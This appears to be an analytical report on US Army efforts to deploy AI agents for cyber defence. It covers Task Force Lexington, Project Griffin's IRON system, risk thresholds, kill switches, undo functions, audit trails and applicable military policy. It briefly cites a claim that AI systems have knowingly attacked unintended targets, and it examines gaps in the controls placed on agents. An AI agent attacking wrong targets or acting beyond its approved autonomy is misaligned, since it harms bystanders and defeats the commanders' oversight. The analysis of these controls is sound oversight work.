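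*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports on ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army programme to build agents that move through an adversary's systems and disable targets. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, calls the instruction to "neutralize" threats "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems have knowingly attacked unintended targets. ECHOTRIBBLE is mainly offensive, and his objection applies less strongly to defence. An agent confined to its own side's network has less opportunity to hit outsiders, though it can still attack the wrong friendly machine.

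### The April exercise and the risk continuum

On 27 April 2026, the US Army brought executives from 14 technology companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike, to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise on AI in cyber defence. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes the scenario, a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an adversary uses AI to launch continuous attacks that adapt faster than people can respond. Participants had to suggest existing products that could help and ways to protect a mixture of old and new networks.

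The exercise was a discussion in which, Breaking Defense reports, each executive offered suggestions and then took questions from officers and officials. It produced ideas but, without a simulation, no evidence of how well an agent would perform. Many of the advisers worked for companies that sell such tools. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, left with a list of 19 points, none about a product.

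The group also discussed which processes the Army could eventually automate completely. Eubank told reporters that if AI only augments people, "we're going to be more behind than we believe", according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). The Army planned to try promising tools within 30 to 90 days.

Eubank's main lesson was that the command needed a "risk acceptance continuum", a policy on how much risk to accept from agents in different circumstances. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, suggested that commanders might accept more risk during a conflict than in peacetime. At that point, the continuum was an idea for Eubank's staff to develop, with no published levels or conditions.

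The threshold calculation suggests that such a policy should depend on the conditions in the table, which change the 50% threshold for isolating the supply server without asking.

| Change from an ordinary night | Threshold for isolating without asking |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Outages and attacks both do ten times as much harm | 52% |
| Each review costs ten times as much, because analysts are overloaded | 26% |
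| Waiting for a review forfeits 90% of the benefit instead of 10% | 10% |
| Same fast attacker, but the server is vital to an operation | 82% |

War by itself barely changes the threshold if it makes outages and attacks more harmful in the same proportion. The best reasons for giving agents more freedom are a faster attacker and more alerts than people can review. Both can occur in peacetime and be absent on some days of a war, so a policy based on measured attack speed and the length of the review queue would make more sense than one that only distinguishes peace from war. The policy would also need separate limits for vital machines, since the threshold for the vital server is 82% even against a fast attacker.

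### Task Force Lexington and the governance board

In April 2026, Army Cyber Command also created Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people who build and train agents. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reports that by August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" and cyber protection elements searching the Defense Department's network every day. The task force had avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of their cost and concerns about governance.

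AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* describes how the task force gives each agent a job that a person would otherwise do, such as data engineer or host analyst. The agent trains to the same standard as a human in that job, then goes on a mission while a person watches. When it makes a mistake, it learns the correct method and trains again.

By October, the task force had planned a cyber protection team made up entirely of agents. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reports that agents practise in an isolated test environment before they work on the Army's network, and that the command loosens their restrictions step by step. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that staff first watch an agent perform tasks, and a governance board within the command then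 decides which of them it may do unsupervised.

In August 2026, Eubank described people as "in and on the loop". He said the command hadn't allowed any agent to accept risk on its own behalf, so people remained responsible for the consequences. In October, he said that all work still had a human in the loop, but Ceder's description of daily check-ins between AI teams and human teams suggests something looser than a person approving every action.

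Giving each agent a narrow job is a sound way to limit its access and define what a test should cover. The human training standard is less suitable as a pass mark, because examiners can take a person's common sense for granted and different people tend to make different mistakes. If the command runs 50 copies of one agent, all 50 may make the same mistake at the same time.

Retraining after each error also has a drawback, because the new version has to build its own record. Eubank says no agent has "strayed to this point", but without the number of actions the agents have taken, an outsider can't calculate how often one might. The accounts of the board also don't describe the evidence it requires, such as a minimum number of checked actions or a maximum rate of wrongful responses.

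Eubank describes an agent that finished in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. That speed explains the interest in autonomy, but the example concerns only analysis, and an agent that analyses quickly could still isolate the wrong machine.

### What Project Griffin asks for

Project Griffin is the Army's attempt to connect detection to action through a planned system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON). Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* reproduces the Army's description of how the system should work. IRON would read alerts from many sensors. When suspicious behaviour meets "specified thresholds", it would analyse the context and command existing security tools to isolate machines or block traffic. It would then record each action in a service ticket.

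DefenseScoop adds that the tools could include Microsoft Defender and Tychon, which manages computers across a network. For now, the commands cover seven functions, from temporarily blocking traffic at the firewall to patching vulnerabilities. Administrators must be able to set, adjust and audit the confidence thresholds that determine the level of response.

These requirements resemble the safeguards that researchers recommend, but the public descriptions leave important parts of them undefined.

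| Requirement | What the public text specifies | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence thresholds | Administrators can set, adjust and audit them | What the score measures, and how anyone validates it |
| Tiered responses | Different thresholds lead to different levels of response | Which actions belong to each tier, and who decides |
| Telling threats from false positives | IRON must do this "intelligently" | The highest acceptable rate of wrongful responses |
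| Master kill switch | Stops pending autonomous actions at higher tiers within seconds | What happens to lower tiers and to actions already under way |
| Undo function | Reverses the commands that agents send to security tools | How quickly, and what to do when an action is irreversible |
| Audit trail | A complete, automatic record of every action | Whether it includes alerts that IRON dismissed |

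The most serious gap is that confidence scores are not validated. An adjustable threshold is useful, but auditing it shows only who changed it and when. Checking whether a score of 95% is reliable also requires comparing past scores with confirmed outcomes.

The kill switch may also offer limited protection, because an agent that acts within a second of deciding will rarely have many actions pending when an administrator presses it. Most of the protection then has to come from the undo function, which can remove a firewall block but can't reverse consequences such as a missed convoy. Adding a short delay before high-tier actions would give administrators time to stop them, but it would also slow the response to real attacks.

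The audit trail will also have a gap if IRON creates tickets only for the actions it takes, because investigators may find no record of an attack that it classified as harmless.

Cost could also affect how well the agent estimates its confidence. Sok warned suppliers against running up large bills for tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Repeating an investigation ten times to count how often the answers agree could cost about ten times as much. A supplier under pressure to save tokens might drop that check, so the Army should specify how it wants confidence measured before it compares prices.

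### The two awards

More than 100 companies or teams responded to the call, which closed on 27 August. The Army narrowed them to ten and then to two. It announced the winners in the last week of October: Amazon Web Services, which had attended the April exercise, and World Wide Technology, a technology services company. The awards are worth $2.6 million in total, according to Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*. World Wide Technology is working with another company, Crogl, to connect agents to the tools and data that cyber teams already use.

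These are small pilot awards, so they don't commit the Army to autonomous response across its network. Pugh said in August that agents would respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future even autonomously" (AFCEA, *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*).

With two suppliers, the Army has a good opportunity to fill the gap in its requirements. It could run both systems silently on the same alerts and compare each system's stated confidence with the confirmed results. The announcement contains no test plan, so it is unclear whether the Army intends to do this.

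### What military policy covers

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the best-known American policy on military autonomy, deals with weapons. It explicitly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it does not cover a system such as IRON. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

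The boundary is less clear for the agents Kott describes, which would run on the computers of vehicles and munitions. The directive would exclude the agent as a cyberspace capability but could still cover the weapon it protects. If the agent deletes or patches a program that helps control the weapon, the weapon in the field differs from the one testers approved. Anyone who installs such an agent would need to test the weapon with the agent acting on it.

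The British Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), applies to AI across defence, so it covers cyber-defence agents as well as weapons. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, assess ethical risks, and manage safety and testing throughout a system's life. It doesn't set a confidence level at which an agent may disconnect a server, so each project has to justify its own.

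In the United States, the exclusion of cyber systems leaves more to be settled by individual commands and in contracts. Pugh acknowledges that autonomous response raises unresolved policy and legal questions. According to the U.S. Army, the department's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 requires staff to remove bureaucratic obstacles and bring AI into every area of operations. For now, the firmest published limit on the Army's agents is Eubank's statement that a human remains in the loop, and the governance board can change that limit one task at a time.
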